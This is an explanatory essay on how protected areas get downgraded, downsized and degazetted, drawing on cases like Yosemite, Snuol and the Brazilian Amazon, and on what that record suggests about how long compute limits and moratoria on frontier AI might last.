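# What the downgrading of protected areas teaches about durable limits on frontier AI

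## Protected-area rollbacks and proposed limits on frontier AI

A protected area is a defined area of land or sea that a government or other body manages, by law or other effective means, for the long-term conservation of nature. Examples include national parks, wildlife sanctuaries and marine reserves. The world had a handful of protected areas in 1900. By 2019 it had more than 200,000, covering about 15% of land and inland waters and 7% of the sea, according to Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat to iconic protected areas*. Dudley writes in *Protected Area Downgrading, Downsizing and Degazettement (PADDD) in the UK* that every protected area is based on the premise that it will stay in place for the foreseeable future.

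Governments often depart from that premise by loosening the rules inside a protected area, redrawing its boundary or abolishing it. Researchers have recorded thousands of these legal changes, dating back to 1892. They call these rollbacks PADDD, short for protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement.

Some researchers and legislators now want lasting limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they fear such systems could cause a catastrophe. These limits are too new for anyone to know how long they tend to last. Protected areas, another kind of lasting limit, have a history of well over a century.

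### The three kinds of rollback

Downgrading is a legal change that allows more human activity inside a protected area without changing its boundary. On 11 June 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation, *Restoring American Commercial Fishing in the Pacific*, that lifted bans on commercial fishing in parts of three marine national monuments, a type of US protected area that a president can create by proclamation. For instance, the waters between 12 and 50 nautical miles from Rose Atoll are still part of the monument, but monument status no longer bars commercial fishing there.

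Downsizing removes part of a protected area by redrawing its boundary. In July 2026, the White House proclamation *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (2026) reduced the Utah monument from about 1.36 million acres to about 121,000. President Trump had already removed about 1.15 million acres in 2017, which President Biden restored in 2021.

Degazettement is the loss of legal protection for an entire protected area. The word comes from the gazettes in which many governments publish their laws. Cambodia created Snuol Wildlife Sanctuary, 750 square kilometres near the Vietnamese border, in 1993 and dissolved it by royal decree in 2018. Nuttall, Olsson and colleagues (2023), in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement in Cambodia*, counted 24 earlier downgradings and downsizings of the sanctuary within a decade.

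A rollback can also be systemic, meaning that a single act weakens many protected areas at once. In 2015 the parliament of the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed a hydrocarbon code that let the government authorise oil exploration inside protected areas. Qin and colleagues point out that this downgraded every protected area in the country.

None of these terms implies that the change was a bad one. In 1990 Ecuador took about 2,088 square kilometres out of Yasuní National Park to grant land rights to the Waorani, an Indigenous people, and extended protection over a slightly larger area at the same time. That is a downsizing, and many conservationists would defend it. (The land titles also restricted the Waorani's right to stop oil companies from drilling there, so the motives may have been mixed.)

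### A change in law, as distinct from poor enforcement

In all three kinds, somebody with authority changed the rules. PADDDtracker, a public database from Conservation International and WWF, applies this criterion strictly. A government permit to quarry in a park where the law had forbidden quarrying counts as a downgrade, but an increase in illegal quarrying does not, however bad it gets. A permit for oil exploration in a park where the law already allowed exploration does not count either, because no rule has changed. A rollback counts as enacted once it is signed, even if no one ever acts on it. The Pacific fishing proclamation met that test on 11 June, although the Secretary of Commerce still had to amend the fishing regulations to match.

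Conservationists have a separate name, "paper parks", for protected areas that exist in law but "are not effectively funded, managed or enforced", as *Improving the role of global conservation treaties in addressing contemporary threats* puts it. The term for any such limit, in conservation or elsewhere, is "paper protection".

In practice the two problems make each other worse, as they did at Snuol. The sanctuary had little money and few staff. The government leased land inside it to companies for plantations. The companies cleared their plots, and other people then cleared the forest next to the plots. Cambodian law barred such leases in protected areas but made an exception for land that was already "ecologically degraded", so clearing the forest, legally or not, made the land eligible for a lease. Nuttall and colleagues found that most of Snuol's forest had gone by 2014, four years before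 the decree that abolished the sanctuary. A provincial environment director told The Phnom Penh Post, "If it wasn't gone, it would not be dissolved." He blamed villagers for the loss, while a local activist blamed the government for handing land to companies.

### Compute, and four kinds of AI limit

A limit on AI has to apply to something definite, as a park's protections apply to the land inside its boundary. Most proposals use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the run's length in seconds. The totals for frontier runs are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

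FLOP, which measures the total work in a training run, is easily confused with FLOP per second (often written FLOPS), which measures the speed of the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Some proposals cap the speed of clusters as well as the size of runs because a slower cluster gives inspectors more time to notice an oversized run.

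The case for using compute to govern AI rests on physical facts about chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four. Large training runs are detectable because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand them over, whereas an algorithm or a trained model is much harder to keep from people. Compute is quantifiable. A small number of firms dominate several key steps of chip production, so governments have only a few places to watch.

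The third of these claims looks too optimistic. The 2024 work holds that compute is easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring and reporting may be easy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the compute rules in the EU's AI Act and in the former US Executive Order 14110 both relied on developers' self-reported figures. Neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every run. Counting chips is possible in principle, but nobody has yet built a system to do it.

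Proposed limits differ a good deal in what they forbid, and four terms cover most of them.

A developer whose training run crosses a reporting threshold takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator, but can still go ahead with the training. The EU and US rules worked this way. Some proposals go further and require a licence above the threshold.

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the compute used to train an AI system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and separates "regulated" thresholds, which bring licensing or monitoring, from "strict" ones, above which the activity is illegal. Only four of the eight give numbers. Their strict thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of the four proposals add a regulated threshold a hundred times lower. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be illegal under two of the four and legal, subject to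 licensing or monitoring, under the other two.

A moratorium bans an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for a fixed term is the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), sets a condition instead. It would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safety. That law must expressly end the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets a much more demanding condition. It proposes a long halt that ends only if humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause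 a catastrophe. Under this proposal, narrow systems, such as those in biology and medicine, would stay legal throughout.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a ban, which has no built-in end, with a moratorium. It would outlaw superintelligence, which their summary defines partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The definition of superintelligence is based on what a system can do and includes no FLOP figure.

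Campaigners' labels do not always match these definitions. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, have called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Their proposal is a moratorium under these definitions because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition.

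### What happens when the forbidden thing gains value

Every limit of this sort has an opportunity cost, which is the gain people give up because the limit forbids a profitable activity. Lawmakers can estimate that cost when they set the limit, but it may change later.

Bears Ears holds uranium, vanadium, copper and other minerals. In the 2026 proclamation, the government argues that the country's need to rely less on foreign sources of such resources is "greater than it was in 2017", and gives this as a reason to release land that even the 2017 cut had left inside the monument. A stated reason is weak evidence of a real one, and the proclamation includes others. Far more of its text concerns the claim that the monument was larger than the law allowed, and it also cites tighter agency budgets. Utah officials, as ABC News' *Trump reduces size of 2 national monuments in Utah* (2026) reports,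 had long argued that the state should control the land. Still, the minerals became a stronger argument against the boundary because conditions outside the monument had changed, while the deposits and the law had stayed the same.

A limit on frontier AI would probably face the same pressure, and the pressure would build faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. If a legislature set a ceiling just above the largest run of the day, and demand for compute kept growing at that pace, then five years later developers would want to do runs about a thousand times larger than the ceiling allowed, presumably because such runs would be profitable. Growth might slow, and larger models might be less valuable than expected, but anyone designing a limit to last has to plan for the case where the pressure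 grows.

So the question is what makes a limit survive a rise in the value of the thing it forbids.

### Legal survival, compliance and effect

A limit can "survive" in at least three senses, and it can do well in one while failing in another. The names below are working terms that do not come from either field.

Legal survival means the limit is still in force and its terms are no weaker than before. Compliance means people obey it. Effect means it achieves its original purpose.

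Snuol Wildlife Sanctuary kept its legal status for 25 years, though it shrank over that time and had little forest to protect for at least the last four years. Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary, created in 1994, kept its full 34,000 square kilometres until 2007, when the government cut it by 90% and oil and gas work began on the released land. Qin and colleagues report that poachers had been severely reducing the oryx population since the mid-1990s, while the boundary was intact, so legal protection did the animals little good without compliance.

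Less obviously, rules can also fail when everyone obeys them. Everyone might follow the rules inside a park while farms and roads surround it and cut its wildlife off from other populations. Development of this kind threatens many natural World Heritage Sites. Similarly, every AI developer might respect a compute limit while better methods let them reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such progress to soon make any fixed threshold out of date.

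A purpose can also outlast the legal protection that first served it. Yosemite National Park in California lost about a third of its land to forestry and mining interests in 1905 and 1906, and more than half of the lost land regained protection as separate wilderness areas in 1964. Roads cut up the forest less there than on the land that never regained protection. Some of that difference may come from which parcels loggers and miners wanted, so it doesn't isolate the law's effect.

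A database of rollbacks shows only whether legal protections have survived. A country with no recorded rollbacks may have parks that work, or parks whose rules no one bothers to repeal because no one obeys them.

### An argument by analogy

Hardly anyone seems to have connected protected-area rollbacks with proposed limits on frontier AI. In December 2026, one web search and one search of a large preprint archive found no work that applies the rollback literature to AI, though searches this brief could have missed some.

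Writers on AI limits have looked for precedents outside conservation. The closest to this comparison is Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which collects cases of technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. It notes that most of the 30-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began came to nothing. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the Chemical Weapons Convention, export controls and vaccine sharing during the pandemic. These precedents are closer to AI in subject than a wildlife sanctuary is. But Maas warns that restraint came more easily where a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff and earned no profit along the way. AI already has paying customers. Protected areas are a useful precedent here because the law forbids people to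 take timber, oil and uranium from them, sometimes for generations, even though these resources have ready buyers.

The comparison is an argument by analogy, and it is only as good as the likeness in each case. A park lies inside one country, so a foreign government cannot mine it while the home government holds back, but a country that limits its own AI training has no such assurance about its rivals. Mistakes in protecting parks can also be easier to undo. More than half of the land that Yosemite lost came back under legal protection nearly six decades later, as wilderness areas outside the park, whereas a developer who finishes a large training run during a brief lapse in the law keeps the model when the law returns.

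Protected areas and AI limits also differ in purpose. Protected areas are meant to last indefinitely, so an observer can treat most rollbacks as departures from the plan. Many proposed AI limits are meant to end once somebody has shown that the danger has passed. A moratorium that lifts because its conditions were honestly met has worked, but a tally of repealed laws would count it the same way as the rollback at Snuol.

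## How often protected areas are rolled back, and why

Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted at least 3,749 rollbacks that governments in 73 countries enacted between 1892 and 2018. Nearly three-quarters (2,705) were downgrades, 698 were downsizings and 346 were degazettements. The changes removed protection from 519,857 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on 1,659,972. The total area affected was about 1.96 million square kilometres, less than the sum of these two figures, presumably because governments loosened the rules on some land before removing its protection altogether.

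The team systematically searched legal archives and consulted experts for the United States and the nine countries of the Amazon. For 66 other countries, they added existing records, some from equally systematic searches and others of cases that researchers happened to notice or members of the public sent in. The count is therefore fairly thorough in some countries and patchy in others. The team calls its totals conservative because legal documents are hard to get in many countries.

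PADDDtracker, the public database of rollbacks, records more than 4,400 enacted in 74 countries by 2020, over an area nearly the size of India. These are the newest global figures. In August 2026 the site's totals still ended at 2020, so they leave out the 2026 changes to Bears Ears and the Pacific monuments.

### One law, many parks

The researchers count a rollback once for each protected area it affects, so a law that loosens the rules in a hundred parks counts as a hundred rollbacks. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that 89% of the 3,749 rollbacks were systemic, meaning they came from acts that covered more than one protected area. Only about 400 came from acts that dealt with a single area.

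In Peru and Colombia, reforms to national laws opened many protected areas at once to mining, agriculture and infrastructure. Australia downgraded much of its network of marine parks in 2018, in what WWF-Australia (2021) called "the single worst downgrading event the world has ever seen".

Laws on other natural resources, as well as conservation laws, can cause systemic rollbacks of park protections. Qin and colleagues give the example of the Congolese hydrocarbon code of 2015, an oil and gas law. People who defend a particular park may closely watch its boundary and budget and still miss a bill like that.

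### The base rate

A simple estimate is that about 1.5% of protected areas have been rolled back. The global count includes 3,048 such areas, and roughly 200,000 protected areas existed when the study came out. Dividing instead by the 303,313 that Protected Planet (2025), the official world database, listed in April 2025 would give 1%, but that total includes parks created after the rollbacks were counted.

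Where researchers have searched properly, the figures are much higher. Apart from the world figure, the percentages below come from Golden Kroner and colleagues.

| Where | Share of protected areas with a recorded rollback | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| World | About 1.5% | Known cases divided by all protected areas, whether or not anyone has searched |
| Brazil | 4% | Recent cases mainly allow hydropower dams |
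| Bolivia | 5% | The law allows extraction in some parks from the start |
| Nine Amazonian countries together | 12% | 245 state-designated areas, 1961–2017 |
| Australia (land only) | 20% | Systematic national search |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 43% | Cannot include the 2015 hydrocarbon code, which affected every park |
| Peru | 43% | Reforms to national laws, many later reversed |
| Colombia | 85% | Reforms to national laws, many later reversed |

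Most of the gap between 1.5% and the other figures comes from how thoroughly people have searched for rollbacks. Qin and colleagues note that systematic studies existed for only 13 of the 73 countries. Elsewhere, a park with no recorded rollback may never have been checked, but it is still counted in the denominator. Dudley writes that British protected areas do lose legal protection, but nobody knows how many cases there are because no central body collects them.

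In SBS's *Australia cuts nature protections*, Carly Cook, a Monash University conservation scientist who worked on the global study, put the Australian total at more than 1,500 changes, about 40% of the world count. Australian governments may well be unusually quick to loosen protections, but they have also been studied unusually closely, and a thorough search can find many more changes.

The higher figures may be biased upward. Golden Kroner and colleagues chose the United States and the Amazon because environmental policy there was changing fast, and such places may have more rollbacks than most. The world figure is almost certainly well above 1.5%, but nobody can say how far above until researchers search a more representative set of countries. They have begun to add countries, with national studies of Cambodia and, in *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), of Myanmar.

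There is no quick way to identify rollbacks by computer. Qin and colleagues warn that comparing old and new versions of the official database produces many false positives, because areas also drop out when somebody corrects a boundary or tidies up a record. Protected Planet's *May 2026 update of the WDPCA and GD-PAME* (2026) removed 26 private protected areas in Colombia and added 77 new areas there. Those removals could be rollbacks, withdrawals by owners or corrections to the data, and we can't tell which from a change in the number of entries.

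A low rate of rollbacks can also reflect weak initial protection. Bolivia's rate is low partly because its law permits extraction in certain protected areas from the day they are created, so drilling permits there do not count as rollbacks. Suriname and Guyana had no enacted rollbacks, but whether that is a good sign depends on what their laws originally prohibited.

Each of these percentages is the share of protected areas that have ever had a recorded rollback, not a yearly risk. Each combines parks a century old with parks created the year before the search. Estimating the chance that a new park goes its first ten years without a rollback would also require the age of every park, including those never rolled back.

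### The rise since 2000

Golden Kroner and colleagues report that 78% of the rollbacks with known dates happened in or after 2000, and 64% in or after 2008. (Their text matches the underlying counts to the wrong periods, but the percentages are correct.) Judging by these percentages alone, governments have become far more willing to undo protections.

Some of that rise would have appeared even if governments had not changed, because the number of parks has grown enormously since 1900. If each park had faced the same small risk every year, most rollbacks would still have been recent. Systemic acts also add sudden jumps. A single US regulation added 186 rollbacks to the record for 2016.

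Better records also raise the count. Mascia and Pailler (2011), in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications*, made a first count from published studies and news reports and found 89 cases in 27 countries. According to the version history in Conservation International's *PADDDtracker Data Release Version 2.1* (2021), the database held 601 cases in January 2014, 721 in January 2017 and 4,597 in May 2019, counting proposals as well as enacted changes. The increase of nearly 3,900 in the last 28 months came largely from researchers finding older rollbacks. A recent decree is probably also easier to find than one from the 1930s, so even a careful search will tend to miss more of the older cases.

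The better evidence for a real increase comes from the Amazon, where the same team searched the whole period in the same way and found that rates of both enacted and proposed rollbacks had risen since the 1960s. It is therefore reasonable to think that some of the global surge is real, though how much is unknown.

### What the rollbacks allowed

For 3,015 rollbacks, the researchers know the immediate cause, meaning the activity or claim that the change in law accommodated. Industrial-scale extraction and development account for 62% of these, and local land pressures and claims, such as settlements and subsistence use, for 28%. Conservation planning, where a government redraws its parks to protect nature better, accounts for under 2%. In PADDDtracker's newer data, the industrial share is 61%.

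Mines and oil wells account for a small part of the industrial rollbacks. Golden Kroner and colleagues attribute 1,339 rollbacks to infrastructure, 170 to mining and 87 to oil and gas. Mining, oil and gas together make up less than a tenth of the cases with a known cause. The counting method probably exaggerates the difference, because a general rule that allows roads or buildings in many parks counts once for every park, while a boundary change for one large mine counts once. Still, much of the pressure on parks comes from fairly ordinary building. Cook told SBS, for example, that Australian governments had opened conservation areas to hotels and marinas.

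The United States best shows why not every rollback should be treated as a failure. Of its 269 enacted rollbacks, 186 came from a 2016 National Park Service regulation that provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants for traditional subsistence. The regulation permits gathering only if it has "no significant ecological impact". It counts as a downgrade because it loosened a restriction in each of those places, but it is hard to see it as damage, since it gave the tribes back a use of the land that the parks had taken from them.

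That one regulation also accounts for more than a fifth of the rollbacks worldwide that the study attributes to local land pressures and claims. Without it, the industrial share of the global total would rise from 62% to about 67%. These percentages are a rough guide at best, since a single rule can shift them this much.

Only 34 of the 269 rollbacks enacted in the US were for industrial extraction or development. But at least 737 US rollbacks have been proposed, 90% of them in 2000 or later, and 99% of those recent proposals were for industrial-scale development. Most proposals fail, but their supporters can try again. Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. Counting only enacted rollbacks can therefore make a country's parks look safer from industry than they are.

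### What Yosemite got back

Governments later reversed 24% of the rollbacks in the global count and 67% of those in the Amazon. A reversal can fully undo a rollback if nobody has yet used the permission it gave. It repairs less if people have built or logged in the meantime, as is evident in Yosemite National Park more than a century later.

The National Park Service's online edition of Alfred Runte's *Yosemite* describes how the largest cut came about. The park created in 1890 included about 65,000 acres of private land and some 300 mining claims, and loggers, miners and land speculators were soon asking Congress to shrink it. In 1904 Congress ordered a study of which parts were "not necessary for park purposes". The three commissioners thought valuable minerals were "a constant menace to the existence of the park", because somebody would always want to mine them. They recommended removing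 the land that held the minerals rather than buying the private claims for perhaps $4 million, which would have left the minerals in the park. Congress agreed and removed 542 square miles in 1905.

Congress added 113 square miles in the north of Yosemite to partly compensate for the land it removed. The new land was mountainous, and the commissioners noted that it had no private holdings or minerals. The removed land included low valleys where animals bred and wintered, and forests with many of the park's oldest and finest trees. Runte observes that if the government gave up land whenever something valuable was found there, Yosemite would end up protecting only what nobody else wanted.

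In 1964 the Wilderness Act brought 57% of the land Yosemite had lost back under protection. *Effects of protected area downsizing on habitat fragmentation in Yosemite National Park* (Golden Kroner, Krithivasan and Mascia, 2016) compares how badly roads had fragmented the habitat on different kinds of land, using four measures that include road density and the size of the patches between roads. Land removed from the park was generally as fragmented as land that had never been protected, but the parcels that regained protection were less fragmented.

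Most of the land removed from Yosemite is now protected again. The park is 77% of its original size, and another 19% of the land first protected has some other form of protection, according to Qin and colleagues. But a wilderness law can only keep out new roads and sawmills. It cannot restore a centuries-old tree felled in 1920, and a study of roads would not detect its loss. The 1913 downgrade that let San Francisco dam the park's Hetch Hetchy Valley also remains in place.

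### Whether new protection makes up for the old

Governments can also compensate for a rollback by protecting something else, as Congress tried to do at Yosemite, but they did so for only 5% of the rollbacks in the global count.

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Ability of new protected areas to counteract losses*, checked whether these offsets replaced what was lost in rollbacks between 2011 and 2020, in 16 territories on land and 4 at sea. Only three of the land territories and one of the marine territories had enacted any offset. The offsets fully replaced both the area and the types of ecosystem lost in just one territory.

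The team then used a more generous test that counted every new protected area in the affected territories, including those unrelated to the rollback. By this count, the territories replaced 63% of the lost protected area but only 38% of the lost coverage of ecoregions, which are large regions with their own distinctive mix of species. They replaced 33% of the lost coverage of threatened mammals' ranges, 31% for threatened birds, 21% for reptiles and 20% for amphibians.

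So governments replaced area much more readily than what it was meant to protect. The 1905 exchange at Yosemite had the same flaw, since it added mountains to the park and removed valleys and forests. Area targets probably encourage this. Under the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, governments have agreed to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030, and a square kilometre that no one wanted to farm or mine counts as much towards that target as any other.

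### Protection that lapses without a change in law

The changes described so far were all written down. In November 2025, Thomas Pienkowski, Matthew Clark and colleagues published a comment in Nature Ecology & Evolution on what they call "conservation abandonment". The term covers legal rollbacks and also cases where the law or agreement stays in place but the people responsible stop doing the work.

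In *Does Conservation Last?*, Pienkowski describes visiting forests in Uganda where communities had agreements to manage the forest jointly with the authorities. Many of the residents he spoke to had never heard of the agreements or did not know they were still active. A database of legal changes would not show this, because the agreements were still in force on paper.

The University of Sydney's *Global nature goals at risk as conservation projects quietly fail* (2025) quotes Clark as saying that "at least one third" of conservation programmes are abandoned within a few years. But a summary from the Pacific environmental organisation SPREP traces the figure to only nine community-based programmes in Africa, in which roughly a third of the participating groups stopped carrying out their duties. Clark thinks the true scale is larger. In Chile, communities' exclusive rights to manage local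 fisheries were discontinued in 22% of cases. Both samples consist of local schemes that depend on volunteers or small communities, and a national park with paid staff may hold up better. Still, the samples suggest that quiet abandonment can be at least as common as formal repeal, and faster.

Official statistics tend to miss abandonment because governments keep counting inactive projects towards their targets. International data lists 28% of the United Kingdom's land as protected, but the University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* cites an estimate by a coalition of wildlife groups that less than 6% is effectively managed for nature. Some of the other 22% may never have been managed well, so the gap reflects all protection that exists only on paper, not just abandonment.

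The problem may grow as governments rely more on "conserved areas", places that benefit nature but often have no legal protection. Where no law sets out what is forbidden, nobody can detect weaker protection by looking for changes in the law. Monash Lens' *Monitoring the level of protection for global conservation areas* describes work by Cook's team on tracking such losses.

Pienkowski thinks abandonment is sometimes acceptable. A project that does not work, or that harms local people, should stop, and some projects end because the threat has gone. He worries most about abandonment that nobody planned, justified or recorded.

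### Which of these findings apply to AI limits

Percentages for parks in the Amazon over half a century cannot be used to estimate the odds that a ten-year moratorium on large training runs will last. At most, the range from zero to 85% among the Amazonian countries is a reason to doubt that a limit will last just because it was written to last.

The finding about systemic rollbacks does apply to compute limits, and the risk is greater. A country with hundreds of parks can make a bad decision about one and keep the rest, but it would probably have only one compute limit, so a single amendment could loosen the rules for every developer at once. The amendment might well be in a law about defence, energy or trade, as the Congolese change was in a law about oil. Anyone who wants to protect a compute limit would need to read those bills too.

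Yosemite's boundary commission is a warning of how such an amendment might look reasonable. A limit causes the most trouble where people most want to do what it forbids, so lifting it there makes the rest much easier to administer. If a government raised its compute ceiling each time a leading developer wanted to exceed it, the ceiling would stay in law and everyone would obey it, but it would forbid only training runs that nobody wanted to do. Offsets could go wrong in a similar way. A government might exempt a few of the largest developers, tighten the rules for hundreds of small ones, and then report that it had more companies under regulation than before.

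One advantage for AI is that changes to its limits can be recorded from the first day. The first recorded park rollback was in 1892, but no one attempted a global count until 2011. A regulator or an outside group could log every change to an AI limit as it happens and what it allowed, so that readers can tell a narrow exemption for medical research from a higher ceiling for everyone. The log would also need to cover things that never appear in a statute, such as how many inspectors the regulator employs and when they last visited a data centre.

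## Predicting which limits will come under pressure

Two parks under the same national law can face very different risks of rollback. Some economists explain the difference by treating a rollback as the result of bargaining between people who want to develop the land and people who want to keep it protected. *What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas?* (Keles, Delacote and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a simple model and tests it on the whole Brazilian Amazon.

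### The bargaining model

In the model, a development agency and an environment agency negotiate over each existing protected area. They can leave it alone, shrink it or abolish it. The team left out downgrades because looser rules do not always weaken protection in practice.

The development agency gains from a rollback in proportion to the area's opportunity cost, which here is the profit people forgo because the land is protected. That profit depends on prices, yields and the cost of travel to market, so a soy field beside a road is worth more than the same field far up a river. The agency wants to reduce every area with any opportunity cost, and it pushes hardest where that cost is highest.

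When an area loses protection, the environment agency's expected loss is the value it places on the area multiplied by the chance that someone will develop the land. If a forest is so remote that nobody would clear it anyway, the agency loses almost nothing, even if it values the forest highly.

High profits attract developers and also make clearing more likely, so both sides have more at stake. A high opportunity cost therefore does not by itself determine which side will win, or whether a rollback would benefit society. Rollbacks would benefit society most where the profit is large and the environmental loss is small, for instance where few rare species live.

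Enforcement also matters. If people have already cleared part of a park illegally, developers have less left to gain from a rollback and the environment agency has less left to save. The model multiplies both stakes by the share of the area that is still undamaged:

- Developers' gain = opportunity cost × undamaged share
- Defenders' loss = value of the area × chance of development without protection × undamaged share

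Suppose that clearing a forest would earn developers 100. The environment agency values the forest at 120 and thinks it has a 75% chance of being cleared without protection, so the agency's expected loss from removing protection is 90. Once illegal clearing has damaged 70% of the forest, the developers' potential earnings fall to 30 and the agency's expected loss falls to 27.

Suppose the environment agency must spend 40 in money, time and political favours to block a rollback. (The published model does not include this fixed amount, which is added here for illustration.) Spending 40 makes sense to save 90 but not to save 27, so the agency gives up.

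This result depends on the fixed cost. Without it, the ratio between the two stakes stays at 10 to 9 however much forest is lost, so the damage gives neither side an advantage. If developers also had to spend 40, they would drop out too, because they could now gain only 30. So a damaged park is at greater risk only if fighting costs developers less than it costs defenders, or if a rollback gives developers something that illegal clearing cannot.

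Using protected land illegally is often impractical or risky. Nobody can build a large hydroelectric dam in secret. A rancher on illegally cleared land can sell cattle but still risks fines and seizures. *Does the Selective Erasure of Protected Areas Raise Deforestation* (Keles, Pfaff and Mascia, 2023) notes that Brazil also made rural credit depend on compliance with environmental rules. Legalising the clearing would remove these problems, so illegal clearing may create a group of people who want the law changed. The model leaves out this effect.

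### Rollbacks across the Brazilian Amazon

The cost of travel has two opposite effects in the model. Land near a city is more profitable, which encourages illegal clearing, but inspectors can also reach it more easily. If easier inspection outweighs the higher profit, parks near cities stay intact and both agencies care most about them. Otherwise, those parks are already damaged, and both agencies care most about parks at intermediate distances.

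In a numerical example from Keles and colleagues, land is worth 10 at the city and nothing at a distance of 10. If enforcement near the city is good, each side's stake falls from 10 at the city to 2.5 halfway out and zero at the far end. If enforcement there is poor, the stake is zero at the city, peaks at 2.5 halfway out and falls back to zero at the far end.

Satellite data on forest loss gave some support to the case in which enforcement is good near cities. Parks far from cities were more likely to have lost some forest, although the share of each park lost showed no clear pattern. If that case holds, developers should want rollbacks near cities, and environment agencies should prefer to give up remote parks. The location of rollbacks would then suggest which side had more power.

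The team compared 51 areas that governments reduced, or proposed to reduce, between 2006 and 2015 with about 280 that kept their boundaries. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of an area changes the odds of a reduction while holding the other features constant. They measured forest loss and economic activity in the years before the reductions, so the reductions could not have caused either.

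| Feature of the area | Change in the odds of a reduction | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest road | About 1–2% lower for each extra kilometre | Holds for strict and mixed-use areas, and for state and federal ones |
| Distance to the nearest city | Slightly under 1% lower for each extra kilometre, fading with distance | Absent among strictly protected areas and among federal ones |
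| Size | About 30% higher if the area is twice as large | Clear overall, weaker in some subgroups |
| Earlier forest loss inside the area | About 17–25% higher if the loss is twice as large | Holds in all the subgroups |
| Number of species found nowhere else | No detectable effect | Tested with controls for differences between states |

About 15% of the areas in the sample were reduced or proposed for reduction. For an area with that average risk, a 30% rise in the odds would mean a risk of about 19%. Such differences are useful for deciding which parks to watch, but they leave much unexplained.

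Which state a park was in mattered more. The odds of downgrading were about a tenth as high for an area in Amazonas as for a similar area in Rondônia. (The paper describes this as roughly 10% lower, but its coefficients imply a reduction of about 90%.) Governments evidently differ in ways that a map of roads and forests doesn't show.

Keles and colleagues conclude that developers and the parks' defenders both had some power over where rollbacks happened. Rollbacks clustered near roads and cities, where developers wanted them, but also in parks that had already lost forest, where defenders had least to lose. If developers alone had decided, we would expect them to have chosen intact land.

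That conclusion is less well supported than the results in the table. The team counted proposals as well as enacted rollbacks because it wanted to measure intentions to remove protection. This helps predict pressure, but a proposal is one side's demand, so it is poor evidence of what the two sides agreed. Earlier forest loss could also raise the risk even if the environment agency conceded nothing, because ranchers on cleared land lobby for legal title.

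The lack of an effect from rare species also fits the model poorly. The model predicts that the environment agency will fight hardest for the most valuable places, so those places should have fewer rollbacks. Either the number of unique species is a poor measure of what the agencies valued, or a park's value protected it less than the model predicts.

### Rondônia and the wider tropics

Rondônia, one of the states where a reduction was most likely, has two well-documented waves of rollbacks. In 2010 the authorities reduced or abolished ten protected areas to make way for the Jirau and Santo Antônio dams, according to *Quanto mais desmatadas, mais fácil de extinguir*, an article on the Brazilian environmental news site ((o))eco. In 2014 the state government tried to reduce or abolish 20 more for cattle ranching, arguing that the land was already deforested and so did not deserve protection.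 Public prosecutors stopped part of that plan.

*Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas* (Tesfaw, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) proposed the bargaining explanation that the later model formalised, and tested it on these events. The study covered 62 protected areas, according to Mongabay's *Protected areas with deforestation more likely to lose status in Brazilian state* (2018). It classed an area as ineffective if it was losing forest at about the same rate as the land around it. Governments were more likely to abolish ineffective areas, and abolishing them led to little or no extra deforestation.

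Comparing each park with its surroundings makes this a better test than looking at forest loss alone. A park under heavy pressure tends to lose more forest and attract more proposals for rollback, even if the loss does not cause the proposals. Nearby land faces similar pressure, so the comparison removes part of that problem.

Michael Mascia, who co-wrote the study, explained the reasoning in an interview with Bertazzo (2018), in *Deforested areas in the Amazon vulnerable to loss of legal protections*. A government that cared only about conservation would not abolish any protected areas, while one that cared only about development would choose which to abolish for reasons such as the best site for a dam, regardless of whether a park had worked. In Rondônia, officials sometimes removed the deforested part of a park and strengthened protection for the rest, which looks like a compromise between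 the two aims.

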